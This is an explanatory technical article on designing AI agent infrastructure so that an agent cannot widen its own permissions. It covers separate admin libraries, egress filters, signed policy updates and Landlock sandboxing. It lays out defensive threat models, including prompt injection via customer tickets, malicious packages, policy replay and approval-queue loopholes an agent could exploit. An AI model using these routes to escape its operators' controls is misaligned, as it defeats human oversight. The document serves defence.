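# An AI agent client that cannot ask for more permissions: omitting admin APIs, filtering outbound traffic and issuing tokens without admin scope

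## What the agent, its host and its operator may each do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model outputs a line such as "read ticket 4182", and the software turns that line into a database call. An agent's permissions, which many sources call capabilities, are the things its owners allow it to do. The agent reaches its model and tools through a client library, a package of functions that a programmer imports.

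Permissions change over time, so some software must be able to change them. A misbehaving agent that can reach this software may be able to widen its own permissions. One answer is to build the client and its surroundings so that the agent has no technical means of requesting or granting itself more. The client library has no functions for changing permissions, the network blocks connections to any destination the policy does not list, and the agent's credentials do not allow it to change permissions.

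### The parts in one example

A company might run an agent for its customer-support staff. The agent may read incoming tickets and draft replies, but it may not send mail outside the company. A member of staff reads each draft and sends it.

The agent process is the running program that turns the model's outputs into actions. It imports the agent-side client, a library with functions for calling the model, reading a ticket and saving a draft. The host daemon, a more privileged background program on the same machine, receives the policy (the written list of permissions), sets up the corresponding restrictions, and starts the agent process under them. The control plane is the set of services, usually on other machines, that store the policy, change permissions and issue tokens (short-lived credentials that a program sends with its requests). The admin API is the part of the control plane's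 interface that changes policy, roles or tokens. The operator is the person or team that writes the policy and may change it.

The agent process takes no part in deciding whether it may send mail. If the head of support decides to start allowing it, the operator edits the policy in the control plane, and the host daemon receives a signed copy of the new version. The mail service then starts accepting the agent's requests.

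TapPass (2026) sets out this arrangement most explicitly, in a reference architecture dated 7 May 2026. The company's product began, by TapPass' own account, as a proxy between agents and model providers, a program in the path of every request that checked it against policy. The architecture of May 2026 is a concept, and the company had not yet built all of it. TapPass' *Identity*, a page from the same documentation, gives each party its own login and its own rights. For the support agent they come out like this:

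| Party | How it proves its identity | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Single sign-on with a second factor | Write the policy, change permissions, read the audit log | Relax a rule set higher up in the organisation |
| Host daemon | A machine certificate, renewed hourly | Apply the policy it receives, start the agent process | Write policy, reach the admin API |
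| Agent process | A token valid for five minutes | Read tickets, save drafts, read its own policy | Send external mail, change the policy, issue tokens |

The host daemon needs a great deal of control over the machine because it configures the kernel, the core of the operating system through which every process reaches files and the network. It has no control over the policy. Operators have limits too. TapPass sets policy at three levels (organisation, project and agent) and applies the strictest rule, so the owner of the support agent cannot permit external mail if the organisation forbids it.

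### Where the separation comes from

Most of these ideas are old. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists eight design principles for protecting data on shared machines, and two of them underlie much of the approach here. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The support agent gets no permission to send mail because drafting does not require it.

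Complete mediation is the rule that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. The mail service would therefore check each time the agent tries to send, rather than rely on a check from an hour ago. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of a check, since someone may have changed the permission since then.

Later, in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) applied privilege separation to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines. Until then, the process that handled each incoming connection kept superuser rights for as long as it ran, so one programming error could give an attacker control of the whole machine. They split that process into an unprivileged child and a small privileged monitor. The child handles all the network traffic, under an otherwise unused user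 ID and, before login, with an empty directory as its whole file system. The monitor waits for requests from the child and checks each one against a list of what is valid at that stage. If the child makes a request that is not on the list, the monitor terminates.

An attacker who takes over the child therefore gets a process that can do very little except make valid requests. Provos and colleagues treated those requests as another possible point of attack and designed them narrowly, so the child can ask for a digital signature but never for the private key that makes it.

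The host daemon and the agent process stand in roughly the same relation as the monitor and the child, with one large difference. In OpenSSH the child may ask, and the rights on its side of the split do grow, because after a successful login the monitor starts a new child with the rights of the logged-in user. TapPass keeps the split and removes the asking. (Other designs for agents keep a request path.)

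### Why the agent process gets the least trust

The company has several reasons to treat its support agent as a potential enemy, even though it wrote the agent, installed it and runs it. These reasons differ in how much control an attacker ends up with.

Prompt injection, the best known of these, is text in the agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. A customer, or someone posing as one, can write a ticket that addresses the agent instead of the staff, and the model receives it in the same stream of text as its legitimate instructions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types to the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document that the agent later retrieves. Cleaning the input and marking off untrusted text both help, but neither is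 reliable yet. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to place checks between the model's output and anything that acts on it.

A model can also produce an unsafe action without an attacker. Silverlock makes this point, alongside the one about injected text, in *The Agent Access Model*, an access design published on Cloudflare's blog. For example, if a ticket seems urgent, the model may output a call to send the reply directly. Telling the model in its prompt never to do this makes such a call less likely, but doesn't block the call if the model outputs it anyway.

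An agent process consists largely of third-party packages, and a malicious one runs with all of the process's rights. Packages that aren't malicious can still have bugs. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 frameworks for building such applications. Attacks through packages are the worst of the cases because the attacker no longer needs to manipulate the model. Code inside the process can skip or rewrite any check that runs there, including checks in the agent-side client.

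*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming. It finds that risks rise with the authority an agent holds, while most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. Such a defence can fail for the same reasons as the agent it protects, which is a good argument for limiting permissions in a way that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

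The threat model assumes the worst case, in which the attacker runs code of their choice in the agent process. They can read its memory (including tokens), call any function in the client or write their own, and attempt any network connection. They do not control the kernel, the host daemon or the control plane, and do not have the operator's login. The set of components that must stay sound is narrower than Dehghantanha's, which includes the model's weights and system prompt. Here the limits on permissions must hold even if the attacker controls the model.

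According to TapPass, such an attacker cannot alter the policy, forge an update to it, bring back an older version, reach the admin API or read the data of other agents on the machine. TapPass says they can still try forbidden tools, though the gateway in front of the model refuses these attempts, and use the agent's current tokens until they expire, in about five minutes.

Five minutes limits the use of a token only if someone has copied it and taken it elsewhere. An attacker who stays inside the agent's process can read each new token, because the control plane keeps sending them to the host for as long as the agent runs. The attacker keeps the agent's permissions until somebody stops the process or revokes its access, so the operator needs a fast way to do that. TapPass plans revocation that takes effect within five minutes, but listed it as a concept for the third quarter of 2026.

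### What counts as an upward channel

An upward channel is any way the agent process can add to its own permissions without a decision by anyone outside the process. Its permissions are the operations that the kernel and the services would accept from it at a given moment. The process would have an upward channel if it could edit the policy through the admin API, obtain a token with wider rights, or write to the policy file on the host. An operator widening the policy on their own initiative does not count, nor does an agent giving up permissions.

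Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access a file X. Answering this requires checking whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may change that, and so on. Similarly, the support agent has an upward channel if it can send mail, edit the policy that forbids it from doing so, or appoint the people who edit that policy.

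An agent may do serious harm with the permissions it already has, without gaining new ones. An attacker who controls the support agent can read every ticket the agent can read, and can write misleading drafts in the hope that a tired staff member sends one. Blocking the ways an agent could gain more permissions doesn't prevent this. It helps to give the agent narrower permissions from the start, such as access only to the tickets in its own queue, and to have staff read its drafts carefully.

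Reporting a status is also harmless in itself. The operator needs information about the agent, and an audit log of the agent's calls changes no permissions. TapPass gives the host's owner, but not the agent, a command that shows which policy version is in force. Reports become a problem if software widens permissions based on them. Silverlock notes that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. In Silverlock's model, the evidence goes to a policy owner as a recommendation, and any approved change applies only to future tasks.

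Asking a person for more permissions is harder to classify. The support agent might add a note to a draft, suggesting that it could close tickets faster if it were able to send mail. The note may well influence someone, but nothing changes unless the operator logs in and edits the policy. TapPass' review queue is a less clear case. When an agent tries to call an unknown tool, the system blocks the call and shows the tool to an operator, who approves, refines or denies it. But the operator can also switch on automatic approval for some tools, such as those advertised by a server that the organisation has registered. If that approval then reaches the agent's own policy, the agent has widened the policy just by attempting a call, which makes the queue an upward channel. The operator can prevent this by leaving automatic approval off, or by approving a server's tools one by one before the agent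 starts.

Finally, an attacker may exploit a kernel bug to break out of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the host daemon started the process. The attacker can then do more than before, even though nobody has granted new permissions or changed the policy. The remedies are to patch the kernel and run sensitive agents on separate machines. The threat model does not cover such sandbox failures.

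### The three layers and how much of them exists

According to TapPass, the agent has no upward channel because of its package design, transport and authentication. The agent's library contains no classes for calling the admin API. The kernel blocks connections to anything outside an egress allowlist, the list of outbound destinations that the policy permits. The agent's tokens have no admin scope, where scope is the part of a token that defines which operations its holder may perform.

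Leaving admin functions out of the client library helps when the model would otherwise choose a dangerous one, because it can't call a function that isn't there. It does not stop an attacker who can already run code in the process, since that code can construct the same request by hand. Under the full threat model, the outbound traffic filter and the limits on the token's scope have to block that request.

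There is little evidence that this design works. TapPass calls its architecture a vision and estimates that about 60% of it existed in May 2026, mainly the gateway, the policy engine, the sandbox and the audit log. TapPass' *Systems view* marks the operator's tool, the host daemon and the agent's library as concepts, so the library that the first layer depends on did not yet exist as a product. TapPass' *SDK (admin)* describes a separate library for the operator, with the status "later". However, the company lists the kernel sandbox as built and the token issuer as shipped.

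There are no test results. In a demonstration script in the architecture document, the agent passes 47 of 50 adversarial probes, but this figure is not a measurement, because the same document lists the test harness among the pieces still to be built.

Silverlock's model offers some support from outside the company. It too has someone declare an agent's scope when the task starts. The agent does not negotiate that scope at runtime, and broader authority requires a newly authorised task. However, this is another vendor's reference architecture, and Silverlock says its guarantee holds only if the agent's actions and traffic cannot bypass the points that check them and the control plane refuses requests when it fails.

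## How permissions reach the agent without a return path

When an operator changes what the support agent may do, the control plane has to send the change to the machine where the agent runs. Anyone who can forge or replace a policy on its way to that host can change the agent's permissions. TapPass' *Sync* describes a delivery system in which the host daemon accepts only signed policies, and the agent can read the result but cannot write to it. The parts that deliver policy were still concepts, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so the stated delivery time of under five seconds is a target rather than a measurement.

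### Enrolling the host

The host daemon can accept a policy only after enrolment, which lets the daemon recognise the control plane and the control plane recognise the host. The operator generates a web link for the support agent and passes it to the host's owner, usually an infrastructure engineer. The link works once and expires after 15 minutes. TapPass puts three things in it: the identity of the agent's sandbox, the public key for checking policy signatures, and a one-time code.

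The owner runs a setup command with this link. The daemon sends the code to the control plane and obtains a machine certificate, which it then uses for mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove who they are. The control plane then cancels the link. When the owner starts the agent, the daemon applies the restrictions, mounts the policy file read-only, drops privileges and only then runs the agent's code. The agent never handles the link or the certificate. According to TapPass, the control plane lists the sandbox as active once it receives the first heartbeat, a short periodic message showing that the host is still running.

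Someone who intercepts the link could enrol their own machine and receive the agent's policy and tokens. The real owner would notice because their own attempt to enrol would fail. TapPass plans a test for this case. The operator should then revoke the sandbox and issue a new link. Someone who altered the link could insert their own public key, so the owner should compare the key with a copy obtained separately.

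### One policy change, step by step

Suppose the operator let the support agent send external mail during a trial and is now ending the trial. Version 16 of the policy allows the mail tool, but version 17 will not.

The control plane merges the rules for the organisation, the project and the agent, works out what they mean for this sandbox, and writes the result as one file. TapPass' *Policy compiler* places all of this work on the control plane's side, so the host receives finished rules. The control plane signs the file with its private key and sends it to the host. For the support agent, a shortened payload modelled on TapPass' samples could look like this:

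```json
{
  "sandbox_id": "support-agent-01",
  "policy_version": 17,
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T10:05:00Z",
  "compiled_policy": {
    "network": { "allow_domains": ["gateway.example.com"] },
    "filesystem": { "workspace": "/workspace" },
    "tools": {
      "allow": ["read_ticket", "save_draft"],
      "deny": ["send_mail"]
    }
  },
  "signature": "ed25519:..."
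}
```

The host daemon makes four checks before it applies anything. If any check fails, it rejects the payload and keeps its current policy.

| Field | What the host checks | What this stops |
|---|---|---|
| `signature` | It matches the public key from enrolment | Forgery, meaning a policy that someone without the private key wrote or altered |
| `sandbox_id` | It names the sandbox enrolled on this host | Delivery to the wrong agent, such as a finance agent's genuine policy arriving at the support agent |
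| `policy_version` | It is higher than the version in force | Replay of an older and wider policy, such as version 16 |
| `expires_at` | It lies in the future | Late delivery of a genuine policy that someone held back |

The version check is necessary because version 16 still has a valid signature. Anyone who kept a copy could resend it, and a host that checked only signatures would restore the agent's mail permission. A host that has applied version 17 rejects version 16, even if the operator sends it. To restart the mail trial, the operator must reissue the old rules as version 18.

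The expiry time covers a case that the version check misses. A host that was offline during the trial might still have version 15, so its version check would accept version 16 even though the operator has since withdrawn it. The host rejects version 16 because it expired five minutes after the control plane issued it. The host also needs to store its current version number where it survives a restart, or an attacker could replay old policies after every reboot.

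These checks work only if the signature covers the whole payload. If it covered only the rules, an attacker could attach a new version number or a different sandbox ID to a genuine policy. TapPass's *Compiled Policy* specifies one signature over the entire bundle.

The strict checks complicate reconnection and token renewal. In TapPass' *Live policy push channel*, a host that reconnects after an outage reports the last version it applied, and the control plane replays what it missed. Stored payloads would have expired by then, so the control plane has to sign the current policy again with new dates. TapPass also plans to renew the agent's tokens through the same updates, but the host would refuse a payload that repeats a version number. Each renewal therefore needs either a new version number or a separate check.

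### The file the agent can read

After the daemon accepts version 17, it writes the policy to a temporary file and renames that file over the old one. Linux does the rename in a single atomic step, so a program that opens the policy gets either all of version 16 or all of version 17.

The host daemon's user ID owns the file, and the file's permissions let its owner and group read it but let nobody write to it. The owner could change those permissions, but the agent process can't because it runs under a different user ID. The agent also accesses the file through a read-only mount, a view of part of the file system in which the kernel refuses all writes. If an administrator sets the file permissions incorrectly, the mount still prevents the agent from changing the file.

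The agent-side client watches for policy changes with inotify, a Linux facility that reports file changes, and reconnects with the new settings. If a new file is renamed over the old one, a single-file mount stays attached to the old file, and so does an inotify watch on it. The daemon should therefore mount a directory that contains only the policy, and the client should watch that directory.

The client needs the file to determine which tools it may call and where to connect, but enforcement doesn't depend on the client reading it. The mail service applies the control plane's policy and never reads the agent's copy.

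### What travels upward

In TapPass's delivery channel, which it calls unidirectional, authority passes only from the control plane to the host, but data travels both ways. The host opens connections to the control plane, fetches its policy after a restart, sends heartbeats and acknowledges each policy version it applies. A background program in the control plane compares the version each agent should have with the last one its host acknowledged, and resends the policy if they differ. TapPass had not settled on a protocol but leaned towards WebSocket, which carries messages in both directions. The same channel would carry measurements of the agent's behaviour.

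All of this is safe as long as the control plane never uses anything the agent sends to decide the agent's permissions. A reviewer can check a design against this rule one message at a time. An acknowledgement can only stop the control plane from re-sending a policy that the operator has already chosen. A fetch request should return the policy for the sandbox that the machine certificate identifies, whatever name the request contains. If the control plane trusted the name instead, a host could ask for the policy and tokens of a more powerful agent.

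The rule is harder to apply to behavioural measurements. TapPass plans to compare each agent with a baseline from before deployment and alert the operator if, for example, the agent starts calling deletion tools ten times as often. The suggested responses include tightening the policy and accepting the new behaviour as normal. Accepting it may mean widening the policy, so a person has to make that decision. Software can tighten the policy on the same evidence without creating an upward channel, but an attacker could provoke the tightening to disrupt the agent's work.

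NVIDIA applies a similar rule to software that manages agents on a host. In its *trusted computing base*, a status file, a process ID or a path that someone could modify never grants authority by itself. The host software must also confirm facts such as when a process started and which user it runs as.

Acknowledgements also need protection, because an agent that could send them could make the operator believe that a narrower policy was in force when it wasn't. The agent would gain no new permissions, but it would keep ones that the operator had tried to remove. Only the daemon should hold the certificate that authenticates acknowledgements, and it should send an acknowledgement only after the new restrictions have taken effect.

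### What can change while the agent runs

Replacing the policy file takes an instant, but some of the restrictions it describes can't change while the agent is running. TapPass uses OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, to enforce them. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* divides them as follows:

| Restriction | What enforces it | Can it change on a running sandbox? |
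|---|---|---|
| Network destinations | A proxy and policy engine outside the sandbox | Yes |
| Access to files | Landlock, a Linux kernel feature | No, the operator must create a new sandbox |
| Process privileges | A system-call filter and a user ID without administrator rights | No, the operator must create a new sandbox |
| Credentials for outside services | The proxy, which swaps placeholders for real keys | Yes |

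An edit to the network policy affects a running agent's next connection because a supervisor outside the sandbox checks each new connection against the current policy. Operators can also approve a blocked destination for a running agent. The file and process rules last until the agent's process ends because OpenShell applies them to the process itself, just before the agent's code starts.

An open connection may outlast a change to the network rules. TapPass' *Kernel ring* describes a plan to let traffic in progress finish, swap the rules in one step, and refuse the next attempt to reach a destination that is no longer allowed. An operator who needs to cut off an agent immediately should stop the process.

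TapPass is less consistent about files. In *Kernel ring*, the host daemon re-applies its rules to a running sandbox after each policy update. *Kernel ring* assumes that loosening some Landlock rules may require a restart but tightening them never does. This would let an operator withdraw access to a folder without interrupting the agent.

The kernel documentation contradicts this. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes the system call that enforces Landlock rules. The call applies them to the calling thread or, with an optional setting, to every thread of the same process, and it has no argument for naming a different process. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) explains that the set of rules attached to a process never changes once created. A process can only move itself into a new set, which adds restrictions to the old ones. The host daemon is a separate program, so it can't use Landlock to tighten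 the rules on an agent that is already running.

The agent process could tighten its own rules if the client library contained code for this. That would help with a well-behaved agent, but compromised code could skip the call. Even a well-behaved agent could tighten its rules only a limited number of times, because each tightening adds a layer and Salaün gives a maximum of 16. Files that the process opened before a tightening also keep the access they had.

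The host should therefore restart the agent when its file rules change. TapPass lists the same procedure for OpenShell's file rules, although elsewhere it promises live updates without a restart. Live updates can work for network rules and tokens, but changing file rules interrupts whatever the agent was doing. If the operator can't wait, the daemon can deny access by changing the files' ordinary permissions. Landlock never overrides those permissions, so the agent's next attempt to open one of the files fails.

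Kernel developers have proposed ways around this limit. Wang (2026), in *[RFC] Landlock*, suggests splitting each set of rules into a fixed part and a part that a supervising program can edit while the restricted process runs. The supervisor could add or remove several rules and apply the changes together. Wang also wants to prevent a process from editing the rules that restrict it, because that ability would create an upward channel inside the kernel. The prototype was buggy and unreviewed in February 2026, and Salaün's documentation of October 2026 doesn't include the feature. A narrower proposal from April, Suess (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 00/20] BPF interface for applying Landlock rulesets*, would let an outside program apply Landlock rules to another program as it starts. This would make restarts easier to control, but it would not tighten the rules on an agent that is already running.

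### What can still go wrong

An attacker who takes over the host daemon can rewrite policy files, open the network, remove any other local restriction and read the tokens of every agent on the machine. TapPass's tentative default is a limit of eight sandboxes per host, so one compromise could expose eight agents. The attacker still has no signing key or admin API credentials, so the mail service continues to refuse the support agent's mail. Running sensitive agents on separate machines also limits the damage, as does keeping the daemon as small as the monitor in OpenSSH. Operators who suspect a compromise should revoke the tokens and refuse the next hourly renewal of the machine certificate.

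A stolen signing key would be worse, because hosts accept any policy with a valid signature. The thief would still need an authenticated connection to deliver a forged policy. The policy key alone would not be enough to issue agent tokens, because TapPass signs those with a different algorithm. But a forged policy could loosen the file and network rules on every host that received it. If it carried a very high version number, hosts would reject the operator's genuine corrections as out of date. Recovery therefore requires a new key and re-enrolling every host. To reduce the chance of theft, the organisation can keep the private key in a hardware security module, which signs data without revealing the key.

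A small configuration mistake could let the agent write to the policy file. In TapPass' sample settings, the agent can write to a folder named `agent-data`, which is in the same directory as the policy. If an administrator granted write access to that directory instead of the folder, the agent could also change the policy. This could affect more than the agent, because in *Kernel ring* the host daemon re-reads the policy file when it applies network and file rules. Keeping the policy in a separate directory makes the mistake less likely. The daemon should also verify the signature and version each time it reads the file, so that it refuses an altered copy.

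A host may also accept a policy that it cannot fully enforce. If a machine doesn't support Landlock, TapPass plans to log a warning and run the agent with weaker protection. OpenShell won't start if it can't protect its own private files, but by default it may skip paths it can't restrict under the operator's additional file rules. NVIDIA offers a setting that prevents OpenShell from starting if any of these rules can't be applied, and an operator who relies on them should use it. Otherwise, an acknowledgement of version 17 might mean only that the host has received it.

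Finally, delivery can stop because of a network fault, an outage of the control plane or deliberate interference. TapPass has chosen to fail closed, so the agent loses access when the system can't confirm its permissions. The agent's short-lived tokens arrive through the same channel, so an outage of more than a few minutes would stop every agent that depends on them. Running several copies of the control plane makes such an outage less likely. Longer token lifetimes would help agents through short outages but give an attacker more time to use a stolen token. TapPass leans towards requiring hosts to enrol again after more than 24 hours offline.

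Token expiry doesn't limit everything the agent can do. According to TapPass, the host checks `expires_at` when a policy arrives. If no new policy arrives, the old file and network rules stay in force past their expiry, and the agent can still read local files and reach any allowed destination that doesn't require a token. Someone who blocks the connection just before the operator narrows those rules could keep the broader rules in place. The host daemon can prevent this by checking the expiry time continuously and stopping the agent once the current policy expires.

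## A client library without admin functions

The agent process reads its policy file and calls its tools through the agent-side client. The operator also needs a library to create agents and change their policies. TapPass plans to keep the two libraries in separate packages, so that installing the agent never installs code for changing permissions.

### Two packages

The agent's package has only a handful of functions. The support agent could use it like this:

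```python
from tappass_agent import Keyring, Client

keyring = Keyring.load()         # read the policy file
client = Client(keyring)         # watch the file for changes
llm = client.gateway_client()    # call the model
tools = client.mcp_client()      # call the permitted tools

@client.on_keyring_change
def reconfigure(new_keyring):    # runs after each policy change
    ...
```

The file, which TapPass calls a keyring, holds the agent's current tokens and its permissions. The host daemon puts the file's location in an environment variable, which the library reads. The model client and the tool client come preconfigured, so the agent's developer doesn't have to handle addresses or tokens.

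TapPass also names functions that this package must never contain, such as `request_more_scopes()`, `rotate_token()` and `negotiate()`. The control plane could refuse these requests, but each function would let the agent process start a change to its own access.

The operator's package looks quite different:

```python
from tappass.admin import Admin

admin = Admin(api_key=ADMIN_KEY)
agent = admin.agents.create(project_id=PROJECT, name="support-agent-01")
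admin.policies.attach_check_pack(PIPELINE, pack="pii-redaction")
```

It can also push policies, rotate keys and search the audit log. It runs on an operator's machine or in an automated job. Its requests go to paths that begin with `/api/v1/admin/`, while agents use paths such as `/v1/messages`.

TapPass also gives a maintenance reason for the split. Agents in production need a small library that rarely changes, while the operator's library has to change whenever the control plane does. A combined package would make every agent install code it never uses.

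### What leaving functions out achieves

An agent's software gives the model a list of tools, often built from the functions in its libraries. If one of those functions changes policy, a developer may put it on the list by accident, or a framework that exposes every public function may add it automatically. A ticket that tells the agent to give itself permission to send mail could then lead the model to call that function. If the library has no such function, the model may still output a call to `grant_permission`, for example, but the software finds no tool with that name and returns an error.

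Omitting a forbidden tool also works better than listing it and rejecting every call. TapPass expects agents to retry rejected calls, so a model with the tool on its list may waste many calls on it.

The split makes review easier, because a reviewer can read the whole agent package and confirm that none of it changes permissions. It also helps with monitoring, because the client never sends admin requests, so any that carry the agent's token must come from other code. The control plane can raise an alert at the first one, and false alarms should be rare as long as operators don't run their own tools from the agent's machine.

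### Keeping admin functions out

Libraries grow, and some developer will eventually want to add a convenient function for changing a policy. TapPass therefore requires a linter, a program that inspects source code without running it, to block any change that adds an admin class to the agent's package. It doesn't specify how the linter should work. A minimal version could search the package for the operator's library and the admin paths:

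```python
from pathlib import Path

FORBIDDEN = ["tappass.admin", "tappass import admin", "/api/v1/admin"]

for path in Path("tappass_agent").rglob("*.py"):
    for item in FORBIDDEN:
        if item in path.read_text():
            raise SystemExit(f"{path} contains {item}")
```

Searching for the path works better than searching for a class called `Admin`, since a class called `PolicyHelper` could send the same requests. The check is meant to catch honest mistakes, and it misses a path that the code assembles from pieces or an admin function imported from another package under a new name. A stricter build would also compare the package's public functions with an approved list, so a reviewer would have to approve every new function, whatever its name.

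Admin functions can also come back through a dependency, without any suspicious change to the agent's own source code. TapPass's two libraries would share some authentication code, and if that code could also issue tokens, every agent would receive that function. The linter should therefore cover everything installed alongside the agent, and the shared package should contain only what both libraries need.

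Generated code is a bigger risk because it can bring back every admin function at once. TapPass intends to generate the operator's library from an OpenAPI description, a machine-readable list of an API's operations, or at least keep the two consistent. If a developer generated the agent's library from the same description, that library would contain a function for each admin operation. Publishing a separate description of the agent-facing operations, and generating the agent's library only from that, would prevent this.

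The agent's tool client uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that provide tools. TapPass's design includes an MCP server with the same operations as the admin library. If the support agent connected to that server, the model would get admin tools even though the client library has none. The agent's policy should therefore list the tool servers the agent may use and leave this one out.

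A library may also have a generic helper, such as `client.request(method, path)`, that can call any endpoint. The text search above would miss it because it contains no admin path. Developers should replace the helper with one function per operation, or at least have it accept only a fixed list of paths. A tool that fetches any URL the model supplies should be replaced or restricted in the same way.

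### Fixed tools and shells

None of this stops an attacker who can run code in the agent process. TapPass's agent package depends on `httpx`, a general-purpose library for web requests, so an attacker could write the missing admin request in a few lines. An agent that can install packages could also install the operator's library. The network filter and the limits on the agent's token have to stop such requests.

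Omitting admin functions restricts an agent more tightly when its tools are fixed. An attacker who controls the support agent's model through a malicious ticket can choose between its two tools and pick their arguments, but no combination of them produces an admin request. This protection depends on the tools working as intended, because a bug that executes text from a ticket, or a malicious package, would let the attacker run code.

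A coding agent usually has a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the model writes, so the model can write the admin request that the client library omits. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon that stores each agent's permissions in files that the agent's ordinary tools won't open. If the operator also grants an unsandboxed shell, a single command could edit those files, and only a review step before the command runs could stop it. The paper assumes that operators withhold this shell, and its security argument doesn't cover agents that have it.

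Removing the shell has a drawback, which Eisenach and colleagues measured on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Each configuration used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts per task.

| Configuration | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
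| L3M without a shell or programs written by the agent | 24.3% |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that an agent without a shell can do about two thirds of what the shell makes possible. The loss is larger when measured by individual attempts, with successes falling from 34 to 18. They also say L3M is untuned, which may explain part of its gap to Claude Code. These figures are rough because they come from only 37 tasks. A shell should matter most for command-line work, so an agent that drafts replies to customers would probably lose much less without one.

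### Separate entrances for admin operations

The operator can make the lack of admin functions in the client library harder to get around by serving admin operations from somewhere the agent can't reach. LatchGate, a gateway that carries out actions for agents, does this with two Unix sockets, which are connection points that appear as files and accept connections only from programs on the same machine.

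According to LatchGate's *API Reference*, an agent can use the client socket to list the available actions, execute one, or check on an approval in its own session. The admin socket is for granting and revoking actions, approving pending requests, extending the list of allowed domains and cancelling all outstanding credentials. Each admin request requires an operator's key and a fresh cryptographic proof. The admin socket is a file, so the host can also leave it out of the agent's view of the file system, and the agent process then can't connect to it even with a stolen operator key.

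Arbiter, a proxy between agents and their tools, puts its admin functions on a separate network port. According to its *Admin API Reference*, operators use this port to register agents, issue tokens, open sessions with a list of authorised tools, and reload the policy. Delegation, in which one agent passes permissions to another, also happens there, and the server rejects any delegation that would give the second agent more permissions than the first has.

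A port separates the two sides less strictly than a socket file, because any program that can reach the machine over the network can try to connect. Arbiter requires an admin key with every request, but anyone who copies the key can use it. Operators should keep the key off the agent's machine and use a firewall to block agents from the port.

TapPass distinguishes admin requests from other requests by their URL path. If both go to the same host, a filter that checks only addresses and ports can't separate them, so the operator needs a proxy that inspects the whole URL. Giving the admin API its own host and address avoids this problem.

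LatchGate's development mode undoes the separation by putting all its endpoints on one network port, which leaves the operator's key as the main barrier to admin access. Production systems should refuse to start in this mode. The operator can test the separation by attempting an admin connection from inside the agent's sandbox and checking that it fails.

The agent-facing side also needs review, because it may contain something that amounts to an admin function. LatchGate's client socket issues leases, which are short-lived credentials, without requiring a login. The caller names the scopes it wants and may include a budget for the number of calls. The server has to cap both according to the agent's policy, or the agent could expand its own permissions through an ordinary client request.

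### Code that does not compile without a capability

In Python, code can call any function it can import. Some programming languages can instead require code to hold a particular value, called a capability, before it performs an operation such as writing a file. This kind of capability is an object inside the program, not an entry in the operator's policy. A compiler that tracks these objects can reject code that uses one it was never given.

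Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built a system of this kind called TACIT. The agent writes its actions as short programs in Scala 3 and sends them to a server, which compiles each program and runs it only if compilation succeeds. The types in the program record which capabilities each piece of code can use. Secret data, for example, comes in a wrapper that accepts only functions without any capabilities:

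```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")

secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)             // compiles
secret.map(s => { file.write(s); s })      // rejected, because it uses file
```

The second function would copy the secret into another file. This needs the capability `file`, and the compiler rejects the function before anything runs. TACIT also forbids type casts and reflection, which could let a program use an object without the compiler checking it. The same mechanism could keep admin operations away from an agent. If the operator supplies no object for the admin API, the agent's code has no object to call, and the compiler rejects any attempt to forge one.

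Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets from a sample software project. They ran 131 trials per model, of which 120 combined an ordinary task with injected instructions and 11 asked for the secrets outright. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With it, neither model leaked anything, and they still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the ordinary tasks correctly.

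They designed that benchmark themselves, so their results on AgentDojo, an existing test of prompt injection, are a useful check. Across 1,926 trials with two other models, one attack counted as a success. In that trial the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review containing the attacker's recommendation of another one. The policy allowed the quotation. The effect on ordinary work varied more. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, against 81.4% for CaMeL, an earlier defence.

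On τ²-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer support, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala with TACIT than when using ordinary tool calls. On a set of coding tasks, MiniMax M2.5 scored slightly lower with TACIT, at 41.7% compared with 43.3% with tool calls.

These experiments are only indirect evidence for a client without admin functions, because they measured leaked secrets and diverted tasks, not whether an agent could widen its own permissions. The guarantee also doesn't cover external commands that the agent's code starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox. Programmers can mark library modules as safe by hand, and a mistake in one of these modules could let an agent bypass the checks. The agent's code also names the folder or hosts it will use, so the operator has to set the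 outer limits elsewhere. If the agent keeps an ordinary shell alongside TACIT, the compiler doesn't check what it does there.

L3M uses the idea in the runtime itself, which its developers wrote in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Every operation on files, the network or other outside resources takes a capability as an argument, and only the module that defines a type of capability can create capabilities of that type. When an agent starts, L3M creates capabilities only for the permissions the operator granted, then offers the model only the tools those capabilities cover.

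An L3M agent can write new tools for itself. Each new tool declares the capabilities it needs, and L3M offers the tool to the model only if the agent already has those capabilities, so writing a tool does not give the agent new permissions.

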